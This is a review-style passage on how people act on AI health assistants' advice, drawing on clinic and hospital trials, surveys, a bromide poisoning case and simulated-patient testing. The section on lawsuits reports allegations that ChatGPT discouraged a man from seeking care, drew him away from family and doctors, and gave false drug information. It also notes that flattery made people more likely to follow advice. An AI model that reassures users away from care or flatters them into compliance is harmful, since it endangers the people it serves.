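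Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 visits, but the study had no comparison group, so we don't know whether a paper questionnaire would have done as well. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study, and many of its authors work for Google. The team did register its plan in advance, which makes it harder to leave out inconvenient results.

Three doctors read each patient's records eight weeks after the visit and settled on a final diagnosis to check AMIE's suggestions against. The final diagnosis was AMIE's first suggestion in 56% of cases, among its first three in 75% and among its first seven in 90%. These are good results for a chatbot that couldn't examine patients or see their records. However, tests confirmed only 46 of the 98 diagnoses. The others relied on a clinician's judgement, and the treating clinician had often read AMIE's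 list first, so some of the agreement may be because AMIE influenced the diagnosis.

Independent doctors who didn't know each plan's source rated AMIE's plans for tests and treatment about as safe as those of the clinic's doctors, though less practical and less cost-effective. Neither patients nor their doctors saw AMIE's plans, so the study can't show what would happen if patients followed them.

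Patients rated AMIE's empathy lower than the doctors who read the transcripts did, and their ratings also tended to be lower than those from actors playing patients in Google's earlier studies. Fewer than half of the patients thought AMIE would keep their information confidential. This may make its answers less accurate, because people who don't trust an assistant may leave out embarrassing details.

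### Trials in Chinese hospitals

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that did have a comparison group. It included 2,069 people who were about to see a specialist at two busy hospitals in western China, about a fifth of them on behalf of a patient. One group used a chatbot called PreA on a phone, a second used it with help from a medical assistant, and a third didn't use it. PreA asked questions for about three and a half minutes and wrote a report for the specialist with a history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

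Patients who used PreA without help had consultations averaging 3.14 minutes, compared with 4.41 minutes for those who hadn't used it. They also found it easier to communicate with the specialist, rating this 3.99 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.44. Having someone help them use PreA made no significant difference to either result. This is encouraging because patients managed by themselves even though many had low incomes and about 15% had no more than a primary school education.

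A shorter consultation isn't necessarily safer. Tao and colleagues found that PreA's reports disagreed with the specialists' notes on the history, diagnosis or tests in only 3% to 6% of cases. But roughly a quarter to a third of the notes were missing the relevant entry, so the true rate of disagreement could be higher. Patients also knew which group they were in, which may have affected their ratings. Specialists rated PreA's reports far above the control reports, but those contained only the patient's age and sex. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a review of AI-assisted intake, points out that the trial tested more than history-taking, because PreA's reports also suggested diagnoses and tests.

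Most assistants in these trials prepare patients for a visit they have already arranged. PCP-Bot, a voice chatbot tested for feasibility in primary care (Rao, Chen and colleagues, *PCP-Bot*), has the same role. The chatbot in a second Chinese randomised trial, *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), is an exception. Tao and colleagues, several of whom also co-wrote that paper, describe the chatbot as effective and say its designers intended it for use at home and prioritised accessibility and helping people understand health AI.

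### What supervision hides

The Boston team was right to supervise so closely because nobody had tried AMIE in a clinic like this before. But each protection also kept the study from testing a situation that users face at home.

| Protection in Boston | What it guarded against | What it left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Staff triaged patients first | Somebody with an emergency chatting instead of going to hospital | Whether AMIE recognises an emergency and sends the patient to hospital |
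| A physician watched each chat | A dangerous reply going unchallenged | How people behave when nobody is watching |
| A physician spoke to the patient afterwards | Made-up facts and misunderstandings | What patients would have believed after the chat alone |
| Every patient had an appointment | Patients relying on AMIE alone | Whether they would have sought care without one |

Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge the first two gaps. AMIE sent none of the study's patients to emergency care, so its ability to refer real patients there remains unstudied. They also suspect that patients who knew a doctor was watching were less likely to challenge AMIE with things they had read online. Manoranjan's and Joy's experiments with insistent users suggest that some models begin to give in to such challenges.

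PreA had less supervision because patients could use it without help, but they saw a specialist soon afterwards. They could correct any misunderstanding within the hour, whether the mistake was theirs or PreA's. These trials therefore provide good evidence that an assistant can collect a history for a clinician, but much weaker evidence about using an assistant to decide whether to see one.

The Fitbit study most closely resembled home use. Daniel could have opened the app by himself at eleven at night, whereas the Boston clinic's triage staff would have sent him to hospital before he used AMIE. But the Fitbit researchers learned outcomes only from participants who saw a healthcare provider and reported the diagnosis. If Daniel went to bed with a bleed and died, he would be counted among the 12,689 participants with no recorded diagnosis, as would everyone whose headache had gone by morning.

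## What people do after the assistant answers

To find out what people do with an assistant's advice, researchers have to contact all the users again, including those who never saw a doctor.

### A follow-up after two to three weeks

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes each (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most discussed a problem with their own health, career or relationships. A randomly chosen control group, about one participant in nine, discussed a hobby or interest instead.

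The team divided the other participants into eight groups, one for each combination of three optional parts of the model's instructions: an emphasis on safety, a request for specific advice, and the participant's personal details. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later and said whether they had followed the advice.

| Participants | Said they had followed the advice |
|---|---|
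| All eight advice groups | 75.6% |
| Hobby group | 59.5% |
| Advice groups, model had personal details | 77.7% |
| Advice groups, model had no personal details | 73.6% |
| Discussed health | 73.0% |
| Discussed relationships | 70.5% |
| Discussed careers | 64.8% |

(The three topics cover most of the conversations, yet all three rates are below 75.6%, so they probably have a different base.)

The hobby group's figure is a reason to be cautious about the others. Nearly 60% of people who had chatted about a pastime also said they had followed the model's advice, which might mean trying a new board game. Someone who took up one suggestion out of six could presumably say yes too. Nobody checked what participants had done, and Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that some may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

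More than 60% also said they had followed advice that the team classed as high-stakes. A language model rated how consequential the advice was, how hard to reverse and how long it would take. Its instructions listed career moves and large financial commitments as high-stakes examples, so the rating doesn't measure medical urgency. Most participants raised fairly minor problems. The trial suggests that people aren't much warier of advice about bigger everyday decisions, but it can't show what they would do in an emergency.

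The study also can't show what happens to people who get bad advice, because the team tried to make sure that nobody did. A second model checked every reply, and GPT-4o wrote a replacement for any that looked harmful. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies and judged 0.09% of all replies potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one of these.

The advice didn't make people feel better. The team combined ten questionnaires, on topics such as mood, sleep and physical symptoms, into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored slightly lower than the hobby group, and by the follow-up there was no difference. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something are more likely both to act and to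 feel better.

Well-being is a poor measure of the quality of medical advice. Someone who sees a doctor about chest pain on an assistant's advice and learns that they have heart disease has made the right decision, but may feel much worse three weeks later.

### Told to call an ambulance

People seem much less willing to follow advice about where to get care. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, analysed 116,890 completed sessions on Symptomate, the symptom checker whose accuracy varied widely in Kopka's review. The researchers work for Infermedica, which runs Symptomate as a free public website.

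Between January and August 2025, English-speaking visitors could choose between two versions. The older one, used in 86% of these sessions, asks multiple-choice questions. In the newer one, users type freely and a language model picks out their symptoms. Both versions send the symptoms to the same statistical engine, which chooses the next question and the triage level. The language model therefore handles the conversation but, unlike the model in ChatGPT or Claude, doesn't decide how urgent the case is.

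After the recommendation, users could say what they intended to do. These are the shares who planned to follow it.

| Recommended care | Chat | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 85.4% | 61.9% |
| Routine consultation | 28.5% | 32.3% |
| Consultation within 24 hours | 30.6% | 33.1% |
| Emergency room | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| Ambulance | 11.5% | 4.9% |
| All levels | 34.3% | 29.2% |

Across both versions, only 66 (about 7%) of the 893 survey respondents who had been told to call an ambulance planned to do it.

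That is less alarming than it looks. No clinician reviewed the sessions, and some of the recommendations were probably too cautious. People who planned to drive to hospital instead of calling an ambulance may have been counted as not following the advice. Some people in real trouble may have closed the page and called for help without answering a survey, and others may have been testing the website with invented symptoms. The researchers also didn't know which country users were in or what an ambulance would have cost them.

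Even so, the difference between 85% for self-care and 11% for an ambulance is very large. This may be partly because self-care advice is the easiest to follow, since a person who wasn't planning to see a doctor doesn't have to change their plans.

Chat users in the table were also more than twice as likely to plan a trip to the emergency room. The conversation may have made them take urgent advice more seriously, but users chose their own version. Frightened people might choose the chat because they want to explain the problem in their own words, and they might also be readier to go to hospital whichever version they used. Marecka and colleagues adjusted for age and sex but did not measure fear.

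Many users also dropped out before the survey. Only 54% of those who started the chat finished it, compared with 73% for the questionnaire. Among those who finished, 31.2% of chat users and 5.9% of questionnaire users answered the survey. The chat figures therefore cover about 17% of the people who started, and the questionnaire figures about 4%. If annoyed users were more likely than satisfied ones to answer after the questionnaire, this alone could produce a gap. Randomly assigning visitors to a version would have solved the first problem but not this one.

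The chat collected slightly more information than the questionnaire, a median of 36 symptoms and risk factors compared with 32, and took about twice as long. It recorded a recent stressful situation in 13.3% of sessions, compared with 1% for the questionnaire. Only the chat included an open question about recent changes in the user's life, though a questionnaire could include one too, and Marecka and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to that question.

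### Telling good answers from bad ones

It isn't clear that people can tell whether an assistant's advice is good enough to follow. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients' questions. Four physicians rated the AI answers for accuracy. The team selected 30 accurate AI answers, 30 less accurate ones and 30 answers from doctors, and showed them to about 300 people in three experiments.

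In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer, and were right about half the time. In the second, 96 participants imagined they were the patient and each rated ten answers without knowing the source.

| | Doctors | Accurate AI | Less accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Found it trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
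| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants rated the less accurate AI answers only slightly below the accurate ones, and about as highly as the doctors' answers. The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance.

One explanation is that the AI answers were easier to read. Participants said they understood them better, and some of the doctors' answers on HealthTap are abrupt and full of typos. But readers who take clear writing as a sign of accuracy will also trust clear answers that are wrong.

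Participants may have failed to spot some of the "less accurate" answers because those answers weren't especially bad. An answer fell into that category if three physicians said it was "maybe" accurate and the fourth said yes. These physicians also seem to have known that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated the answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors' answers.

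In the third experiment, the team told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The label made little difference, except that people trusted the accurate AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. Telling people that an answer comes from an AI may therefore do little to make them careful with wrong answers.

GPT-3 is old, and its answers averaged only about 40 words. Shekar and colleagues expect the problem to persist with better models because those still make convincing mistakes. Newer models should make fewer of them, but we need a new experiment to test whether people can spot the ones that remain, preferably with participants who are asking about their own health.

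Other features of a conversation may persuade people to follow advice whether or not it is right. In the AI Security Institute's trial, participants were more likely to follow the advice if the model had flattered them, although this finding was exploratory and the overall measure of sycophancy showed no effect. Giving the model personal details raised the share who followed its advice by about four percentage points. Luettgau and colleagues suspect that the effect could be larger in products that remember months of conversations.

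### Visits skipped and visits made

Several surveys have asked people whether AI kept them away from a doctor. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* asks the most precise question, which is whether information or advice from AI led the respondent, in the past 30 days, not to see a provider they "otherwise would have seen."

Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 14% of recent users said yes, which they estimate amounts to 14 million American adults. The 14 million figure is probably too high, since it implies that more than a third of adults had recently used AI for health, while the same article puts the share at a quarter.

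In a British survey of 2,093 adults by King's College London in March 2026, 15% said they had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service. Of those who had sought health advice from AI, 21% had decided against professional care because of a chatbot's response (King's Health Partners, 2026). The 21% figure is higher than Gallup's 14%, but Gallup asked only about the previous 30 days.

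In KFF's poll, 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had used it for mental health advice. Young people were less likely to follow up. Among adults under 30, 36% had used AI for physical health advice and 21% had done so without following up, which is more than half of the young users.

None of these surveys can distinguish a dangerous delay from a sensible decision not to see a doctor. Many people who ask a chatbot about a cold or a diet don't need a doctor, and a skipped visit frees an appointment for somebody else. An assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week told PBS she didn't necessarily have time for something that felt minor. She may usually be right about what is minor, but Daniel would have considered his headache minor too.

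It's also hard to say how unusual these figures are. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* cites another KFF poll in which 64% of people who used social media for health information said they often don't follow up with a provider. The two polls' questions are worded differently, so comparing them doesn't show that AI users are more careful, but people were acting on unchecked health information before they had chatbots.

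AI also leads some people to seek care or helps them use it. Among the recent users in Gallup's survey, 59% had used AI for research before a visit and 56% after one. Almost half (46%) said it had made them more confident when talking to a provider, 22% said it had helped them identify a problem earlier, and 19% said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. However, 11% said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe. These are users' own judgements, so the 19% might include someone who skipped a test they needed.

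Users generally like the answers they get. The Pew Research Center found that nearly everyone who uses chatbots for health finds the information helpful. Among KFF's respondents who used AI for physical health, 92% were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, though only 19% were very satisfied.

Trust is harder to measure. KFF found that 69% of people who used AI for physical health trusted it a great deal or a fair amount for reliable health information. In Gallup's survey, Raynes and Maese report that a third of users trusted the information, a third distrusted it and a third did neither. Gallup's neutral option probably explains much of the difference. Only 4% trusted the information strongly, but 14% had skipped a visit because of it, so many people must be acting on information they don't strongly trust.

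Cost may be one reason, because some users who doubted the AI's advice had no other advice available. In households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% of recent users had used AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more.

### The man who replaced his salt

Case reports can supply the medical facts that surveys lack. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, describes a 60-year-old man with no history of psychiatric illness who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him.

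His blood test showed too much chloride, one of the two components of table salt. He was very thirsty but suspicious of the water staff offered him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily.

The doctors suspected bromism, which is poisoning by bromide, a substance once common in sedatives. Bromide is similar enough to chloride to interfere with the hospital's blood test. The man's bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

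As he recovered, the patient explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and found only advice about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still well two weeks after he left.

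The case report establishes the poisoning beyond reasonable doubt, but ChatGPT's part in it is much less certain. The doctors never saw the conversation, and they inferred from the dates that the patient had used either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. He said he had read that bromide could replace chloride, but the doctors think ChatGPT's answer was probably about replacing it for some other purpose, such as cleaning.

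They also asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride. The reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. The model could therefore give such an answer, but the man may not have received the same one. He may have mentioned food, or received a warning and ignored it.

If he did ask about chemistry without giving any context, the failure began with his message, as Daniel's did. The answer would have been correct for a swimming pool, and the assistant might have prevented the poisoning by asking what he wanted the chloride for. But he was already distilling his own water and eating a diet so restricted that he lacked several vitamins, so he might have found bromide some other way.

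When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms. These state that its services aren't for diagnosis or treatment, but the man doesn't seem to have been seeking either.

### Allegations in court

Plaintiffs allege more direct harm, but no court has yet tested the claims below. On 22 July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, he alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before he had a life-threatening pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

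According to the complaint, Winters consulted GPT-4o for months about symptoms such as dizziness and unstable blood pressure. Quartz (2026) reports that it allegedly told him to stay home and rest in a recliner, and that he would need professional attention only after eight to ten more episodes. *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a statement from his lawyers at Tech Justice Law, adds that the model appealed to his faith and drew him away from his friends, family and doctors. OpenAI says that ChatGPT isn't intended to replace medical professionals.

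Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes a family's suit alleging that ChatGPT gave their son, Sam, false information about drugs and did not actively encourage him to get help as his risk increased. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said Sam had used an earlier version that is no longer available. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a third suit, which alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health.

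Lawyers choose which parts of a conversation to describe in a complaint. They also choose cases in which somebody was badly hurt, and the same two legal organisations worked on the Winters and overdose suits, so these cases can't show how often such harm occurs. But they could eventually provide better evidence than the bromide report of what the user typed, what the model replied and what happened next, because a court can examine the full conversations.

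Most tests would also miss the pattern alleged in the Winters case. A vignette test scores one reply, and the Oxford participants finished within a single session. If the complaint is accurate, the harm built up over months, as each reassurance made the next one easier to accept.

### A mildly abnormal result

Documented benefits are harder to find, partly because nobody writes a case report when an assistant correctly tells someone that a rash is harmless. On a Johns Hopkins Medicine blog, a hospital doctor describes a patient whose chatbot had made a dramatic recommendation based on one mildly abnormal test result. The doctor found this unsettling but credited the chatbot with getting the patient to look at the results and bring a question to the appointment.

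The patient trusted the chatbot enough to worry about its reply, but also trusted the doctor enough to ask about it. Without an appointment, the patient might have worried needlessly for months or received unnecessary treatment. People without regular access to care trust AI health information slightly more than others do, according to NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, so the people least able to check an answer with a doctor may be a little more likely to believe it.

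### Trusting too much and too little

Some of this evidence suggests that people rely on assistants too much, and some suggests that they ignore good advice, as when the Oxford participants dropped correct suggestions. Both can be true, even within the same group.

Suppose 100 people ask an assistant for advice, it is right for 80 of them, and 75% follow the advice whether it is right or wrong. Then 20 people ignore good advice and 15 follow bad advice. If the developer makes the assistant more persuasive, so that 90% follow it, only 8 people ignore good advice, but 18 follow bad advice. The total number of mistakes falls from 35 to 26, but more people are harmed by following the assistant's advice.

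To reduce both kinds of mistake, people have to follow good advice more often than bad. If 90% of 80 people given good advice followed it, and 30% of 20 people given bad advice did, 8 people would ignore good advice and 6 would follow bad advice. The participants in Shekar's experiment only weakly distinguished good advice from bad, although some of the answers they were supposed to distrust may have been fine.

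A single person can also make both mistakes, because people care what following the advice would involve. Most of the Symptomate users who were told to look after themselves planned to do so, but very few of those told to call an ambulance did. The man with leukaemia whom Manoranjan and colleagues describe ignored his oncologist because he trusted an AI.

Daniel wants to go to bed, and he wants his headache to be a migraine. He'll believe the assistant if it says it's a migraine, but if it tells him to go to hospital, he may decide that chatbots always say that. A survey would record that he followed the advice in the first case and ignored it in the second, although he would have gone to bed in either case.

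## Simulated users as a substitute for people

Following people takes weeks, and a developer may have replaced the model before the results are ready. Many developers and researchers therefore test assistants on simulated users, which are language models instructed to play the patient. Manoranjan and colleagues used one to play the patients who insisted on a wrong diagnosis, but they had decided in advance how those patients would behave. Predicting how people would fare is harder, because the simulated users have to leave out the same details and misread the same replies as people do.

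### Building a simulated Daniel

To test an assistant on Daniel's headache hundreds of times, a tester starts with the case text, which gives Daniel's age, his history of migraine and how fast the headache came on. The text usually leaves out the diagnosis so that the simulated Daniel can't give it away. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) takes its cases from the objectives of the Korean medical licensing exam and also rewrites each one as the patient's own experience.

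The next part is the persona, a description of who the patient is and how they talk. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026) defines five ways of speaking and three ways of behaving. A patient with limited health literacy says they take a "morning pill", while a proficient one says they take 20 milligrams of fluoxetine. A cooperative patient answers the question, a distracted one mentions that the dog wouldn't eat, and a combative one calls the question dumb.

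The tester then decides what the patient reveals and when. In one script from *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the patient begins with the main complaint and mentions other symptoms only when the doctor asks or they become relevant. The KMed developers modelled their lay users on the HealthChat-11K conversations and separately set how much each user discloses in the first message. The software keeps undisclosed facts in a private record and removes each one once the patient mentions it.

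A program then passes messages between the assistant and the simulated patient. The assistant sees only the conversation, while the simulated patient also sees the case and the instructions. The exchange ends after a set number of messages or when the simulated patient leaves. In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) found that their early simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The team had to instruct these users to end the conversation once they were no longer getting useful information.

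Finally, the tester scores the result. The tester can score the disposition the simulated patient chooses, as in a user test. More often, another language model grades the assistant's replies, which makes the exercise a model-alone test with a longer conversation.

If the tester instructs the simulated Daniel to mention the sudden onset only when asked, the test measures whether the assistant asks. It can't show how many real people would leave it out, because the tester made that choice in advance. It also can't show whether they would know the answer if asked.

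### The appeal

Belli and colleagues use simulated users to test how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. They recommend 100 personas with two conversations each, and in May 2026 they put the cost at about $220 for each company's model. They decided against using real people partly because of the expense and partly because asking somebody to pretend to be suicidal raises ethical questions.

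Simulated users save less money when the test covers everyday symptoms. Bean and colleagues paid their participants about £2,900 in total, not counting fees or the researchers' own time. But collecting the data took nearly eight weeks, which is a long time for a developer who wants to check a change before releasing it.

Simulation also lets a tester change one thing at a time. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) gives the same medical facts to five personas and a neutral patient, which differ in traits such as trust, patience and willingness to volunteer information. A tester can also test the old and new versions of an assistant with the same simulated patient. A real participant can't repeat the same conversation with the second version, because they already know what the first one told them.

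### The Oxford comparison

Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o in place of every participant. It played each of the ten patients ten times with each of the three assistants, for 300 conversations, and answered the same two questions at the end.

| | Simulated users | Real participants |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right disposition | 57.3% | at most 44.2% |
| Named a relevant condition | 60.7% | at most 34.5% |

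The simulated users did better than people on both questions, so a developer relying on them would have overestimated how well real users do. Their decisions also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, either all ten simulated users chose the right disposition or none of them did. Real participants with the same scenario and assistant disagreed with one another. A tester who saw ten correct decisions out of ten might call a scenario safe, even if half of real users would get it wrong.

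This uniformity is unsurprising because each repeat used the same model and instructions. The ten repeats added little information about how different people might behave.

A tester could still use simulated users' scores that were too high if they were lowest in the scenarios where people had the most trouble. For each assistant, Bean and colleagues checked this by fitting a straight line to ten points, one per scenario, with the simulated users' score on the horizontal axis and the participants' score on the vertical axis. The slope shows how much the participants' score rises, on average, when the simulated users' score rises by one point.

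| Assistant | Slope for dispositions | Slope for conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

If one scenario scored 30 points higher than another in simulation, it would score about 30 points higher with people if the slope were 1, and about 10 points higher if the slope were 0.33. With a slope near zero, it would be about as likely to score lower as higher.

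A developer who can test only three of the ten scenarios on people might choose the three where simulated users named the fewest relevant conditions. With a slope near zero, this works no better than choosing three at random. The developer may also leave out the most dangerous scenario because the simulated users did well on it.

The simulated dispositions may be somewhat more informative than their slopes suggest, at least for GPT-4o. Nearly all the simulated scores were 0% or 100%, while people's scores probably covered a narrower range, which would limit the slope. If people's scores ran from 20% to 60%, for example, the slope could hardly exceed 0.4 even if the simulation had sorted the scenarios perfectly. A narrow range can't explain the slopes for the conditions, because any consistent tendency for simulated and human scores to rise together would still give a positive slope.

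Ten points are very few for fitting a line, and the margins of error for conditions are wide enough that a modest relationship could still exist. The team also added this comparison after registering its plan for the main experiment. Still, a developer who wants to rely on simulated users needs evidence that they predict people's results, and this comparison provides hardly any.

The simulated users may have done so well because some of their correct answers came from GPT-4o's own medical knowledge rather than the assistant's advice. Their instructions included the sentence "You do not have any medical knowledge", but an instruction doesn't remove that knowledge. GPT-4o was also given the whole scenario, which had been enough for it to choose the right disposition about two-thirds of the time in the model-alone test. Having the simulated users answer without an assistant would show how many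 they could get right on their own.

### A larger comparison, in customer service

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people on a much larger scale, but none of its 165 tasks was medical. They were customer-service tasks, such as booking a flight or returning an order. In the study, 451 people played the customers and talked to an AI agent running on GPT-5.2. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

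The researchers combined their results in the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of the scores compare behaviour: style of writing, how much information the customer gives at a time, how they clarify things, and how they react when something goes wrong. For each habit they measured, the researchers calculated

100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*),

where *M* is the simulator's figure and *H* is the figure for people. For example, 29.0% of people's messages were short, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's, which gives 100 × 2 × 1 / 30, or about 7. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives about 48. The fifth score compares how often the agent succeeded with simulated and real customers on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares their ratings of the agent.

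Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and GPT-4o, which had played the Oxford patients, scored 71.2. DeepSeek-V3.1's score is an average that includes 87.6 for its reactions to problems but only 45.1 for its style.

Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, while a real customer might just ask for help with a return. The simulated customers also complained less when the agent made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode": the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

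The simulated feedback was also too positive. When GPT-5.1 and the participants rated the same conversations, GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 55% of the scale's length for the agent's human-likeness and by 18% for its overall quality. But GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than the participants about whether the agent had completed the task.

Zhou and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to clinical conversations. Their participants were playing a part, like the ones in Oxford. But both studies found that simulated users get better results than people, and giving all the details at once would help a health assistant too. The gap could be wider in health, because a customer who leaves out an order number can look it up when the agent asks, but Daniel may not know how fast his headache came on.

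### More careful simulated patients

Shawon and colleagues tested a chatbot that interviews people with depression and recommends an antidepressant. They based 60 medical profiles on data from a large American health study and combined them with different ways of speaking and behaving to produce 500 conversations.

The chatbot has to match each fact the patient mentions to an entry in a medical vocabulary. Its first choice was right for 47.6% of the facts when patients had limited health literacy, 69.6% when they had functional literacy and 81.9% when they were proficient. Its drug recommendations also got worse as literacy fell.

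The patients had the same medical facts, so the wording must have caused most of the difference. But some of the rewording removed information. The simulator could turn "individual psychotherapy" into "talked to someone", which might mean a friend, and no chatbot could tell which was meant without asking. The test shows that this chatbot fails when answers are vague, which is worth knowing before its release, but it doesn't show how many patients answer so vaguely. Shawon and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked their simulated patients against real ones, and plan to do so in a trial. They used GPT-4.1 for both the patient and the chatbot, which may have made each unusually good at interpreting the other's messages.

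*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated patients with people. It tested seven language models in two frameworks used to train counsellors by simulating patients with depression. The human patients averaged 18 words per message, and the simulated ones between 64 and 319. Human patients mostly began by going over their problems without much reflection, and more than 40% were still doing so after 16 messages. The simulated patients had largely stopped doing this by the third message and soon sounded more positive. A chatbot tested on such patients might get credit for an improvement that would have happened whatever it wrote.

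The framework mattered more than model size, and the highest-ranked combination used one of the smallest models, Llama 3.1 8B. Hoang and colleagues suggest that larger models write too coherently to pass for people in distress. Twenty mental health professionals largely agreed with the ranking when they compared simulators at least four places apart. However, the human conversations came from actors and paid volunteers, since real therapy sessions are private.

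Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues compared ten models with actors who play patients in medical training. They took 21 interviews about breathing problems, kept the clinician's side unchanged and had each model write the patient's replies. The actors averaged 12.9 words per reply. Mixtral-8x7B averaged 89.7, but GPT-4o averaged 11.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 13.2, so simulated patients don't have to be wordy.

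Even when the models' replies were the right length, they differed from the human actors' replies in other ways. Every model used fewer fillers and hesitations than the actors, and as a group the models expressed more fear, disgust and sadness. Their replies also followed the clinician's questions more closely. No model came closest to the actors on every measure.

In the second round of Google's interviews, almost nobody directly answered the assistant's questions. A simulated patient that answers every question would make such an assistant look much better at collecting information than it is, which could badly mislead someone testing whether it asks good questions.

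### Can anyone recognise a realistic patient?

Researchers often check a simulator by asking experts whether its conversations look real. In *VeriSim* (2026), for example, evaluators rated the simulated patients 4.05 out of 5 for realism on average. Belli and colleagues warn against concluding much from such ratings, including those of their own conversations. It isn't clear what raters should compare the conversations with. Clinicians may think of therapy sessions, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot. The same objection applies to simulators modelled on actors talking to clinicians.

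A simulated patient's rating may also depend on the model interviewing it. *DIPSY* (2026) left two interviewing models out of its realism check because they kept repeating questions. This forced the simulated patient to keep repeating its denials, which could have lowered its rating. Using a language model as the judge is cheaper but riskier. *PatientHub* (2026) cites earlier work in which such judges' ratings were only weakly, or even negatively, correlated with experts' ratings.

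Judging conversations one at a time, even perfectly, would miss the main problem in the Oxford results. Ten simulated Daniels could each write a believable message that mentions the sudden onset, and a clinician would rate all ten as realistic, although half of real patients might have left it out. To detect this difference, researchers have to compare how often a behaviour occurs in simulated and real users. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) made this comparison for counselling clients, and its simulator matched the real mix of client actions better than other simulators did. The paper still uses the simulator mainly to compare counselling methods with one another, and doesn't treat its results as evidence that a method works on real people.

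### One short prompt and an old model

The Oxford comparison can't show that all simulated patients fail to predict people's results, because the team tested a crude simulator. GPT-4o played the patient from a one-paragraph prompt, with instructions to use lay language, keep its messages reasonably short and not invent symptoms, but with no personality and no rules about what to hold back. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the PSI-Bench results suggest that a simulator's design matters a good deal.

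A newer model probably won't solve the problem by itself. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) told several models to act as chatbot users and tested whether software could distinguish their messages from people's. The best of these, GPT-5.6-Sol, wrote messages that were too polished and complete, and at least one of three detectors classified its messages as human in only 10.2% of conversations.

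Better instructions may not be enough either. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona for GPT-5-mini based on what they had learned about real customers. The persona brought some of the model's habits closer to people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The trial covered only 50 tasks, and a different persona might work better.

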